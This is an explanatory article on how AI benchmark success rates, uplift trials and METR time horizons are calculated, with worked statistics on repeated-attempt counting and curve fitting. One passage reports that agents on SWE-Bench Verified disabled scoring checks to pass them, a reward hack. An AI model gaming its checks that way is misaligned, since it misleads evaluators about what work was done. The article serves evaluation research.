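# Baselines, success criteria and time horizons in measuring AI task completion and capability uplift

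## How a success rate and an uplift figure are calculated

Researchers can measure what an AI system can do by giving it a fixed set of tasks, called a benchmark, and counting how many it completes. This count gives a success rate, the share of attempts, tasks or people that meet a stated criterion. Many of the systems tested on benchmarks are agents, in which a language model works in a loop, running programs and reading the results, until it submits an answer or runs out of time. Researchers can also give the AI to people and compare their results with those of people who work without it. They call the difference uplift.

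Four choices shape these figures. The counting rule determines how several attempts at one task become a single number. The success criterion determines which attempts count as successes. The time limit cuts off attempts that might have succeeded later. The comparison group, people who have no AI or some other tool, provides a second success rate, and uplift is the difference between the two rates. A benchmark score is calculated without a comparison group, but a reader still needs one to judge whether 45% is good. Usually that is a human baseline, the measured performance of people on the same tasks.

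### Counting repeated attempts

Language models produce text partly at random, so an agent can solve a task once and fail it the next time. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the effect on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues from real software projects for an agent to resolve. They ran each of twelve setups ten times. The success rates of a setup's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the models' sampling randomness to zero did not remove the spread.

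Suppose an agent makes four attempts at each of ten tasks. It succeeds on all four attempts at three tasks, on two attempts at another three, and on none at the remaining four. That makes 12 + 6 = 18 successes in 40 attempts, a single-attempt success rate of 45%. The agent solves six of the ten tasks at least once (60%) and three every time (30%). Counting a task as solved only if more than half the attempts succeed would also give 30%, because two out of four is exactly half.

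Two of these rules have standard names. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. In the example, pass@4 is 60%, pass^4 is 30%, and pass@1 is the single-attempt rate of 45%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) credits the estimator for pass@k to Chen and colleagues, who worked on code generation, and pass^k to τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents use tools and talk with a user. Pass@k suits someone who can easily check results and try again, while pass^k suits a company that lets an agent issue refunds unattended.

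The single-attempt rate alone does not distinguish these situations. A second agent might also succeed in 18 of 40 attempts, but solve eight tasks twice each and two tasks once each. Its single-attempt rate would also be 45%, but its pass@4 would be 100% and its pass^4 would be zero.

Evaluators often record more attempts than the k that interests them. For a task with c successes in n attempts, the estimators are:

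pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and it is zero when b is larger than a. In a random draw of k of the n recorded attempts, the fraction in the first formula is the chance of drawing only failures, and the fraction in the second is the chance of drawing only successes. For example, if k = 2 and the agent solved a task twice in four attempts, there are six possible pairs of attempts. One pair contains two failures and one contains two successes, so pass@2 is 5/6 and pass^2 is 1/6. Tasks that the agent always solved score 1 on both measures, and tasks it never solved score 0. Averaged over the ten tasks, pass@2 is 55% and pass^2 is 35%.

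The order of these steps affects the result. Calculating pass@2 from the overall 45% success rate, as 1 − 0.55², gives 70%, because it treats all ten tasks as equally hard. Milletarì and Kundu therefore compute the metric for each task first and then average the results.

The estimator for pass^k also returns zero whenever c is smaller than k. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which tests agents on business workflows with 20 attempts per task, uses (c/n)^k instead to keep those tasks above zero, but this overestimates pass^k on average. An agent with no successes in a handful of attempts may still be able to solve the task.

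The gap between the rules is wide on real data. For one agent in the SWE-Bench Verified experiment, Bjarnason and colleagues found a single-attempt rate of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. Any of the three could be reported as the headline success rate. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, asks evaluators to state which rule they used.

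### What counts as a success, and out of how many

Some benchmarks score an attempt as either right or wrong, while others grade it and set a pass mark. *Claw-Eval* (2026) sets its pass mark at 0.75 and tests how much the ranking of models depends on that choice. Raising the pass mark to 0.80 gave a ranking with a Kendall correlation of 0.93 with the original, where 1 means the two rankings agree completely. Raising it to 0.90 gave a correlation of 0.74.

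An automatic scorer can also pass work that it should fail. A reward hack is an attempt that satisfies the scorer without doing the task as intended. The US standards agency NIST found that agents on SWE-Bench Verified disabled the checks to pass them in at least 0.2% of the logs it reviewed.

A success rate needs rules for which attempts count in the denominator, because some end without an answer. Suppose that, of the 22 failures in the example, four hit the time limit and two were refusals by the model. If all six count as failures, the rate stays at 18/40, or 45%. Excluding the refusals raises it to 18/38, or 47%, and excluding the timeouts as well raises it to 18/34, or 53%. The right treatment depends on the question. A customer would count a refusal as a failure, but someone estimating what a model could do with its safeguards removed would treat it more like a missing observation.

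Attempts that crash because of the test equipment should not always be excluded from a success rate. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment that ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents, under six different limits on memory and processing power. Loosening the limits from the strictest setting to three times the recommended resources cut infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the success rate hardly changed because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Excluding them would have overstated the model's success rate. With no limits, errors fell to 0.5% and the success rate was 6 points higher than at the strictest setting, partly because the agent could use methods that need more memory and processing power.

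Some tasks are themselves broken. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists three kinds of fault in the earlier version: outside software that had changed since the benchmark's release, resource limits too tight for a valid solution, and instructions that did not match the tests. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found such defects in 28 of the 89 tasks. Repairing them raised scores by up to 12 points across 19 agents but left the ranking nearly unchanged. Faulty tasks may therefore make a claim such as "succeeds at 46% of tasks" quite inaccurate while having little effect on comparisons between models.

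Benchmark maintainers sometimes delete tasks instead of repairing them. Terminal-Bench removed eight tasks for version 4.0: two that the latest models always solved, two that drew refusals, two with public solutions and two with unresolved quality or compatibility problems. Deleting unsolved tasks raises a score and deleting easy ones lowers it, as the invented example shows.

| Counting rule | All ten tasks | Without two unsolved tasks | Without two always-solved tasks |
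|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 18/40 = 45% | 18/32 = 56% | 10/32 = 31% |
| At least one of four | 6/10 = 60% | 6/8 = 75% | 4/8 = 50% |
| All four | 3/10 = 30% | 3/8 = 37.5% | 1/8 = 12.5% |

### How precise the rate is

A confidence interval gives a range of plausible values around an estimate. If a study were repeated many times, about 95% of its 95% intervals would contain the true value. The 40 attempts in the example are not independent tests of ability, because the four attempts at each task share that task's difficulty. An interval based on the ten tasks runs from about 18% to 72% around the 45% estimate, while one that treated the attempts as independent would run from only about 30% to 60%. In a simulation by Milletarì and Kundu with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, treating every attempt as a separate task made the standard error, the usual measure of an estimate's uncertainty,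 almost three times too small.

The wider interval is for accuracy on tasks in general. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. More attempts at the same ten tasks can make the estimate of benchmark accuracy as precise as the evaluator wants, but accuracy on the larger population stays uncertain until the evaluator adds tasks. Two models can differ clearly on the benchmark without differing clearly on the larger population.

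### Uplift as a difference, a risk ratio and an odds ratio

In its plainest sense, uplift is the change in what people achieve when they have the AI, compared with a stated alternative such as an internet search, but usage varies. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that the UK AI Safety Institute ties the word to harmful use, while RAND applies it to any gain in human performance. The paper favours the term "treatment effect", because "uplift" presumes an improvement and AI can also make no difference or leave people worse off. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) calls the notion "not well defined" and argues that it should follow from an explicit account of the risk, including who the actor is and what resources they have.

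Three common measures compare the success rates with and without AI. The difference is the rate with AI minus the rate without it. The risk ratio is the rate with AI divided by the rate without it. The odds ratio is the odds with AI divided by the odds without it, where odds are successes divided by failures. For example, a 5% success rate means odds of 5 to 95.

| Success without AI → with AI | Difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
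|---|---|---|---|
| 5% → 10% | 5 points | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 50% → 55% | 5 points | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 40% → 80% | 40 points | 2.0 | 6.0 |

In each of the first two rows, AI produces five extra successes per hundred people, but a report could say that success "doubled" in the first and rose "by a tenth" in the second. The first and third rows have the same risk ratio, 2, but differ eightfold in extra successes. The control group's success rate also limits how high a risk ratio can go. If half of the people succeed without AI, the ratio cannot exceed 2, and if nobody does, it is undefined. Odds ratios are close to risk ratios when success is rare and diverge from them as it becomes more common. In the last row, the odds ratio is 6.0 but people are twice as likely to succeed with AI, so reading it as "six times as likely" overstates the risk ratio by a factor of three.

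### Random assignment, dropouts and power

A gap between two groups is evidence about the AI only if the groups were otherwise alike. Random assignment, in which chance decides who gets the AI, makes them alike on average, even in traits nobody measured. Without it, the people who choose to use AI may be keener or more skilled. Those who work without the AI being tested form the control group. The *Principles and Guidelines* warn that some researchers call this group the "baseline", while others use that word for participants' own scores before the study. Companies also measure danger against a baseline in their safety rules, and it may be neither of these. A before-and-after comparison can't replace a control group, because people also improve with practice.

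How a trial counts dropouts can reverse its result. Suppose a trial randomly assigns 50 people to use AI and 50 to a control group without it. With AI, 15 succeed and 2 drop out. Without it, 10 succeed and 20 drop out. The full analysis set includes everyone who was randomised and counts dropouts as failures, so the success rates are 30% with AI and 20% without, a risk ratio of 1.5. The per-protocol set includes only participants who followed the study plan to the end, so the rates are 15/48 (31%) with AI and 10/30 (33%) without, and AI appears slightly harmful.

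This is probably because the control group lost the people who were struggling most. The guidelines list this risk but describe it as inflating the apparent effect of AI, when losing the weakest members of the control group makes the effect look smaller. They recommend that the main analysis keep everyone in their randomly assigned group, whether or not they used the AI. This measures the effect of offering access, which is a separate estimate from the effect among people who used the AI.

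Even with the full analysis set, a trial of this size gives an imprecise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the 10-point difference runs from roughly −7 to +27 points, so the data are compatible with no effect.

Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. It depends on the number of participants and on how strict the test is. With the conventional threshold, which allows a 5% risk of a false alarm, a trial needs about 430 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%, and about 1,560 per group for a rise from 50% to 55%. The *Principles and Guidelines* give the example of a trial with 30 people per group that has less than a 20% chance of detecting a moderate effect. That figure fits the much stricter 0.5% threshold they recommend for new claims; at the conventional threshold, the chance is about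 one in three. When small trials do find an effect, their estimates of its size tend to be too high.

The same arithmetic applies to comparisons between models. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with the typical run-to-run variation they observed, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 complete runs of each agent, and a 1-point improvement takes 36.

### Three meanings of time

The guidelines propose a template in which a trial report states the population and task, the AI condition, the size of the effect with its confidence interval, the comparison and the study period. The study period is easy to confuse with two other quantities that are also measured in hours or days.

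A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which the model is predicted to succeed at a stated rate, such as 50%. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates it by fitting a curve to the model's results on tasks of many lengths. The horizon describes the difficulty of the work a model can do, so a model with a four-hour horizon may need only minutes for a task that takes a person four hours.

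A time budget is the time, or the amount of computing, that one attempt is allowed. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives agents eight hours per task, long enough that leading models rarely or never run out. Tighter budgets can change results substantially. When Buchanan and colleagues kept the OpenAI model fixed but changed the software that connects it to its tools, accuracy fell by up to 29.9 points. A larger budget per task closed the gap, so the shortfall came from the time limit rather than a lack of ability. Leaderboards therefore depend on equal budgets. In September 2025, Terminal-Bench's maintainers asked the team behind an agent called OB-1 to resubmit its scores with the correct time limits (*Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts*, 2025). The team did so, and OB-1 returned to first place.

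A study window is the calendar period within which a success must occur to be counted. In an eight-week trial, a participant who finishes in week nine counts as a failure, even if the work is good. The window can also affect the size of the uplift. Suppose that 20% of the AI group and 10% of the control group have finished after four weeks, and that 50% and 40% have finished after eight. The difference is 10 points on both dates, but the risk ratio falls from 2 to 1.25.

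## Humanity's First Exam and the counting of repeated attempts

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (November 2026) tested 18 AI models on 544 short questions that most people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. On a single attempt, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. When a question counted as correct only if the model answered it and its close variants correctly on every attempt, the same five averaged 86%. Both figures come from the same recorded answers and differ only in the counting rule.

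### How the exam scores consistency

The questions form 136 families of four. Each family contains an original question, called the seed, and three variants that need the same skill but can have different answers. In one family, every question asks for the colours of particular letters in a picture of coloured text. The seed asks about the second letter of each word, and one variant asks about the third.

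Each model answered every question six times, without web search or other tools, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro marked the answers against a reference. The single-attempt rate is the share of these 3,264 answers that were correct. The consistency score, family pass^4, is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly on four attempts each, for a total of 16 correct answers. To calculate it, Kelly and colleagues find pass^4 for each question, multiply the four results in each family and average over the families.

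A question with six recorded attempts scores 1 if all six were correct, 1/3 if five were, 1/15 if four were, and 0 otherwise. A model that gets 23 of 24 attempts right in a family therefore has a single-attempt rate of 96% but a family pass^4 of 33%. This makes the score very sensitive to rare failures. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on 1.6% of attempts, and counting those refusals as failures lowered its family pass^4 from 67.4% to 63.0%.

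### Why the two figures differ

The gap between the two figures depends on whether a model fails at random or always on the same questions. Suppose a model is right 97% of the time. If each attempt has an independent 3% chance of failure, the chance of five correct answers in a row is 0.97⁵, or 86%. If the model always fails the same 3% of questions and passes the rest, it still answers 97% of questions correctly on all five attempts. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) gives the general formula for independent attempts, in which pass^k is the single-attempt success rate to the power k, and notes that real runs often depart from it.

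The 86% figure matches the exam's result only by coincidence, because the exam requires 16 correct answers. If the 16 attempts were independent, the five best models would fall to about 60%. The table compares their average scores with the two extremes.

| What the model must get right | If all errors were random | Observed | If errors always hit the same families |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 97% | 97% | 97% |
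| Four attempts at one question | 88% | 96% | 97% |
| Four attempts at each question in a family | 60% | 86% | 97% |

These models almost always get the same result, right or wrong, when they repeat a question. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, fell only from 97.8% on one attempt to 97.5% when all four attempts had to be correct. But failures on different questions in a family are close to independent. If they were fully independent, the family pass^4 of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon would be 77.4%, and the actual figure was 80.5%. Repeating a question therefore adds little difficulty, and the 16 attempts at a family lower the score about as much as five independent attempts would.

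Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on just one question. A missing skill would produce a different pattern, because a model that could not identify colours would fail the whole colour family. Different models often failed the same question. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. In total, 78 of the 108 attempts at that variant failed, compared with 11 of the 324 attempts at the other three questions. Some detail of that variant probably causes most models to fail, even though the task is the same.

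Weaker models make more random errors. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from questions a model never answered correctly, and half from questions it answered correctly only some of the time. More computing mainly removes this inconsistency. At a low reasoning setting, GPT-6.2 Astra solved 97.9% of questions at least once in four attempts, the same as at its highest setting, but its family pass^4 was 74.3% instead of 92.4%.

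### What the human comparison covers

Kelly and colleagues had four raters answer each seed question using pen and paper or a plain notepad. None of the raters had written or reviewed the question. Across 315 candidate seeds, they were right 80.3% of the time. The researchers kept a family only if at least three of the four raters solved its seed, and removed another 115 families for ambiguous questions, wrong reference answers and similar faults. On the 136 remaining seeds, raters were right 90.8% of the time and typically took about a minute.

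The five best models outscored the average rater on single attempts, even though the rule for keeping seeds had raised the human score.

The 86% has no human equivalent, because no person answered the same seed twice or answered any of the variants. A person with an independent 90.8% chance on each of the four questions in a family would get all four right only 68% of the time, even with one attempt at each. People's errors may be less random than this assumes, but the exam does not show that people are more consistent than models.

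To check whether the models were just failing the questions that people find harder, the researchers recalculated the results for the 86 families whose seed all four raters had solved. The models' consistency hardly changed. People and models also had different strengths. Raters were most accurate on questions about pictures (84%) and least accurate on mathematical and step-by-step tasks (76%), while the models scored 83% on pictures and 98% on mathematical and step-by-step tasks. Misread pictures accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers.

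### Questions chosen because models failed them

A seed entered the exam only if at least one of five models, among them GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The variants went through a similar filter with seven models. The researchers also required "shock value", meaning a failure would look absurd in such a capable system. Finally, they dropped one variant from each family, usually the one that models passed most often, unless the quality check had flagged another.

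A 3% error rate on the exam therefore doesn't imply a 3% error rate on easy everyday questions. Imagine 10,000 everyday questions, of which models always fail 100 and always pass the rest. The everyday error rate is 1%, but an exam built by this rule would contain only the 100 failures, and models would score zero. If they failed only 10, the everyday error rate would be 0.1% and the exam score would still be zero. Estimating the everyday rate from the exam score would require knowing how many questions the rule had excluded and how well the candidate questions represented ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues accept this, and describe their questions as "selected to expose model blind spots".

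The exam probably overstates how often models fail on comparable easy questions. It may also exaggerate the gap between the two counting rules, because one failure is enough for a question to be included. If each of the five models fails a question on 5% of attempts, there is a 64% chance of at least one failure in the 20 attempts, so the exam includes many questions that models fail only some of the time.

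Comparisons between models are safer, but only for models that weren't used to select the questions. Five of the seven models used for selection also took the finished exam, and their single-attempt rates were 60% to 85%. They trail the top models partly because the questions were chosen to be hard for them. Of the 18 models in the main results, 16 came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions.

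### Consistency in tests of agents

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k as a measure suited to customer service. Its agents talk with a customer, played by another language model, and change orders or flight bookings under a company's rules. An attempt succeeds if the database ends in the one correct state and the agent has given the customer the required information. GPT-4o, the best agent tested, succeeded on 61% of attempts at the retail tasks, but its pass^8 was below 25%.

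Independent errors would have caused a larger drop, cutting GPT-4o's pass^8 to 2%, so most of its failures must have fallen on the same tasks. Models differ greatly in how concentrated their failures are. On the business tasks in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Claude Opus 5 had a single-attempt rate of 66.5% and a pass^20 of 47.5%, while the smaller Qwen3.8-27B had 51.7% and 10.9%. The benchmark's formula makes both pass^20 figures somewhat too high, but the contrast is large. Claude's reported pass^20 is more than four times Qwen's, although its single-attempt rate is only 15 points higher.

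Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tried to measure consistency separately from accuracy. They ran 15 models five times on each task in two benchmarks, GAIA (165 general assistant tasks) and the airline part of τ-bench. They used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. An agent that cannot pass a faulty task will fail it every time, which can distort measures of consistency.

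Their measure of outcome consistency is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Two agents can both succeed on 60% of attempts but differ in consistency. If one always solves the same 60% of tasks and fails the rest, its consistency is 1 and its pass^5 is 60%. If the other has a 60% chance on every task, its consistency is 0.04 and its pass^5 is 8%.

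Rabanser and colleagues found low outcome consistency in all the models. They also calculated an overall reliability score from consistency, how well agents cope with disturbances such as rephrased instructions, and how well agents' stated confidence predicts success. This score improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose substantially.

Humanity's First Exam seems to contradict this, since family pass^4 rose from 54% to 87% between OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol. But the single-attempt success rate also rose, from 87% to 97%, and family pass^4 tends to rise with it. Outcome consistency doesn't have to, because an agent that fails a task every time scores as fully consistent. If it starts solving the task half the time, it becomes more accurate but less consistent. The exam's short questions are also much simpler than the agents' tasks, so progress on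 one may not carry over to the other.

Rabanser and colleagues consider the objection that sufficiently capable models will be reliable anyway. They agree that a perfectly accurate model is perfectly consistent, but argue that current agents are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks.

### Which counting rule fits which use

Pass@k is the right measure for someone who can recognise a success, retry easily and stop after the first one, such as a programmer with good automatic tests or an attacker who needs only one break-in to work. If a model succeeds on 10% of independent attempts, an attacker who makes 20 attempts has an 88% chance of at least one success, so a safety evaluation that reported only the 10% would badly understate the danger.

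Retrying helps less when a model repeats the same errors. On Humanity's First Exam, four attempts raised GPT-6.2 Astra's score only from 97.8% to 97.9%. Calculating pass@k from the single-attempt rate, as if attempts were independent, can therefore overstate what an attacker gains from retrying. Failed attempts can also alert defenders. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success, and defenders notice one in five failures and then shut the attack down. The attacker's overall chance of success is then at most 36%, however many attempts they make.

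Most of the 18 models score 100% on the exam's "at least once" measure, which requires only one correct answer among 16 attempts at four different questions. This requirement is too weak to show what a user could rely on, because someone who cannot check the answers gains nothing from an occasional success.

A service that acts without supervision needs to succeed every time. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish such agents, whose output is final, from agents whose work a person reviews. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, but they consider it unacceptable as an autonomous system. The scores of current coding agents depend heavily on how repeated attempts are counted. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), scores fell by a factor of two to three when agents had to solve a task in all three attempts rather than in at least one.

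Even for a service, pass^k does not replace the single-attempt rate. A company whose agent fails on 3% of requests will disappoint about 30 customers in every 1,000, whether the errors are random or fixed. Pass^k helps show whether the company can do anything about these failures. If the agent always fails on one kind of refund, staff can take over those cases, but if it fails at random, every kind of request needs supervision. Consistency also matters more when tasks depend on each other. A job with 20 steps, each with an independent 97% chance of success, finishes correctly only 54% of the time.

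The number of attempts, k, should depend on how the model will be used. The tests described here use 20 or fewer. If a model answers one question correctly six times out of six, its failure rate on that question could still be as high as 39%, at 95% confidence. A company would need about 3,000 attempts without an error to show, at the same confidence level, that the failure rate on a particular request is below one in 1,000.

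## METR's time horizon and how it is fitted

A success rate depends on how hard the tasks are, so 60% on one benchmark may reflect more ability than 80% on another. METR therefore reports a time horizon instead, usually the task length at which it predicts a model will succeed on half of its attempts. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure when the best model's horizon was about an hour. By November 2026, the best models had horizons of about a work week.

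The measure works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. In its 2025 announcement, METR reported that the time a task takes people strongly predicted whether a model would succeed at it. METR suggested that agents struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step.

### From task results to a horizon

Most of METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The task suite METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks, which take people from about a second to 30 hours. Each task is self-contained, with clear instructions and an automatic scorer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a long task must be a single piece of work. Solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each solve one.

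METR finds a task's length by paying skilled professionals to attempt it and taking the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If two people succeed, one in one hour and the other in four, the geometric mean is two hours. If METR has no reliable timing, it uses an expert's estimate.

To test a model, METR gives it tools through connected software and adjusts this setup using a small, separate set of tasks. It then runs the model six times on each task in the main set, limiting the time and tokens (the units of text a model processes) for each run. Reviewers check that the model had enough tokens and look for reward hacks, rescoring runs where necessary. Each run's final score is pass or fail.

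METR then fits a curve to the results. In the formula below, p is the predicted chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% time horizon and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and p is 1/2. For each model separately, METR finds the values of h and b that make the observed passes and failures most likely. Solving the formula for t gives the horizon at any other success rate:

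p-horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/b)

At 80%, the term in brackets is 1/4, so the 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon. A shallower curve makes the gap wider.

The tasks belong to about 80 families of similar tasks. A large family could dominate the fit, so METR divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks then counts as much as four single-task families. To get a confidence interval, METR repeatedly draws random samples of families, tasks within those families and runs of those tasks, and refits the curve to each sample. The interval reflects how much the horizon might change with a different set of tasks of the same kind.

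### GPT-5 at different success rates

In August 2025, METR first estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes (137 minutes) for a 50% success rate and 25 minutes for an 80% success rate. These two numbers determine the whole curve. Setting (1/4)^(1/b) equal to 25/137, or about 0.18, gives b ≈ 0.8, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a little over 40%.

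| Required success rate | GPT-5's horizon | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12.5 hours | calculated from the curve |
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | METR |
| 80% | 25 minutes | METR |
| 90% | 9 minutes | calculated from the curve |
| 95% | under 4 minutes | calculated from the curve |
| 99% | about half a minute | calculated from the curve |

The same model can therefore appear to handle tasks that take people a morning or only half a minute, depending on the required success rate. That rate also affects how large an improvement looks. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, compared GPT-5 with OpenAI's earlier o3. The horizons for o3 were 1 hour 32 minutes at 50% and 20 minutes at 80%. GPT-5's horizon was about a half longer than o3's at 50%, but only a quarter longer at 80%.

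METR does not report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more very short tasks, which are harder to design and to time people on. The result would also be much more sensitive to faulty tasks and to the method of analysis. For example, if 2% of the short tasks had broken scorers, no model could reach 99% at any length. Small changes elsewhere on the curve would also shift the result. If GPT-5's 80% horizon had been 35 minutes instead of 25, its calculated 99% horizon would have tripled to a minute and a half.

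The half-minute figure is therefore extrapolated from the curve and does not show that GPT-5 fails at one-minute tasks more than 1% of the time. METR cites research suggesting that even people fail at 0.5% to 1% of trivial tasks. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace, because the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends.

### What a 50% chance means for a single task

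A model can have a 50% success rate because it fails at random or because it fails the same tasks every time. When the best models repeated questions on Humanity's First Exam, their failures were mostly on the same questions each time. METR found that GPT-5 fell between these two patterns. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it solved about a third on every run, failed about a third on every run, and had mixed results on the rest.

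If every run had been an independent coin toss, six runs would have given mixed results on 97% of these tasks. If GPT-5 succeeds half the time on the tasks with mixed results, then after one failure on a randomly chosen task, a second attempt would succeed only about 17% of the time, because a task it fails once is likely to be one it never solves.

The same pattern appears across models. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models. If runs were independent and the fitted curves correct, a model would have had the same result on every run for about 60% of its tasks, but the actual share was 83%. Tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in how hard they are for a particular model.

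### How the analysis changes the estimate

In March 2026, METR corrected an error in its curve fitting. Its code had included a penalty on steep curves, a technique called regularisation, which made every curve slightly too shallow. The strongest models passed most of the tasks, so most of their data lay at lengths where they usually succeeded. A shallower curve through those points falls to 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, had less effect on earlier ones, and generally raised 80% horizons.

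In a note published that month, METR examined other assumptions, using as its main example Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest 50% horizon, about 12 hours. When METR changed every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into a success, the model's horizon fell to 9 hours, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones.

This happened because the standard curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. A few careless failures there count heavily against a steep curve, so the fitted curve is shallower, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% horizon. Removing those failures steepened the curve and nearly doubled the 80% horizon, to over two hours.

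They also tried about ten other ways of relating success to task length. Some capped the chance of success at 99.5%, some used curves that allow for more failures on easy tasks, and others assumed no particular shape. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizons from reasonable methods varied by a factor of about 1.5, and the 80% horizons by a factor of 2. To compare the methods, the researchers left out one family of tasks at a time and predicted its results from the rest. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted best, which suggests estimating a separate slope for each model mostly adds noise.

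| Change to the analysis | Effect on recent models' 50% horizons | Effect on their 80% horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the mistaken penalty | down by up to 20% | generally up |
| Use another reasonable curve | down by up to 35% | up by up to 100% |
| Leave out public tasks | Opus 4.6 down by 40%, most others within 10% | mostly down |
| Cap task lengths at 8 hours | down by 10–15% | smaller change |
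| Correct for noisy task lengths | down by about 30%, but possibly by 0–60% | up by about 20%, but possibly by 0–50% |

A few tasks can have a large effect on a model's measured time horizon. About 15% of the suite is public, including all five tasks from RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems. Without the public tasks, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from RE-Bench, where Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor, Opus 4.5, on four tasks, including one where its success rate was 100% compared with 0%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR considers the scores legitimate.

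The last row of the table is the least certain. METR estimated that 80% of single human timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times are therefore likely to include many overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. To estimate the size of this effect, METR added more random error to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. This assumes that the trend continues below the existing level of error, where there is no data.

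Most of these changes lower the 50% horizons of the best models, though allowing for people's failed attempts would raise them. METR found that reasonable choices generally gave horizons within its published confidence intervals, but those intervals are very wide. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally but still concluded that progress had been much faster than expected. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra had forecast a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year.

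### Difficulty is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes

The standard curve also assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty, whether a task grows from 2 to 4 minutes or from 2 to 4 hours. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks. They replaced the logarithm of human time with a spline, a flexible curve that could bend but not slope downwards. They used the same spline for all 26 models, so it converts human time into a common measure of difficulty for AI.

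The spline was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. On average, half-hour tasks were barely harder for the models than two-minute ones. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same size on METR's chart.

Nguyen and Fithian built two statistical models around this spline. The simpler one only changes the shape of the curve. The fuller one also gives every task its own difficulty, scattered around the spline, and allows for similarities between tasks in a family and between repeated runs. They fitted each model on four-fifths of the task families and predicted the results on the rest, repeating this until they had predicted every family. Both models scored better on average than the logistic curve with a shared slope on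 all 12 measures of accuracy. For most individual AI models, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, so the evidence comes mainly from pooling all 26.

The correction matters most for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the generation of GPT-4. Some of these models' new horizons fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same, so the reanalysis gives little reason to revise the latest horizons. Nguyen and Fithian's result weakens the assumption that every doubling represents an equal gain in ability, but they do not dispute the exponential trend.

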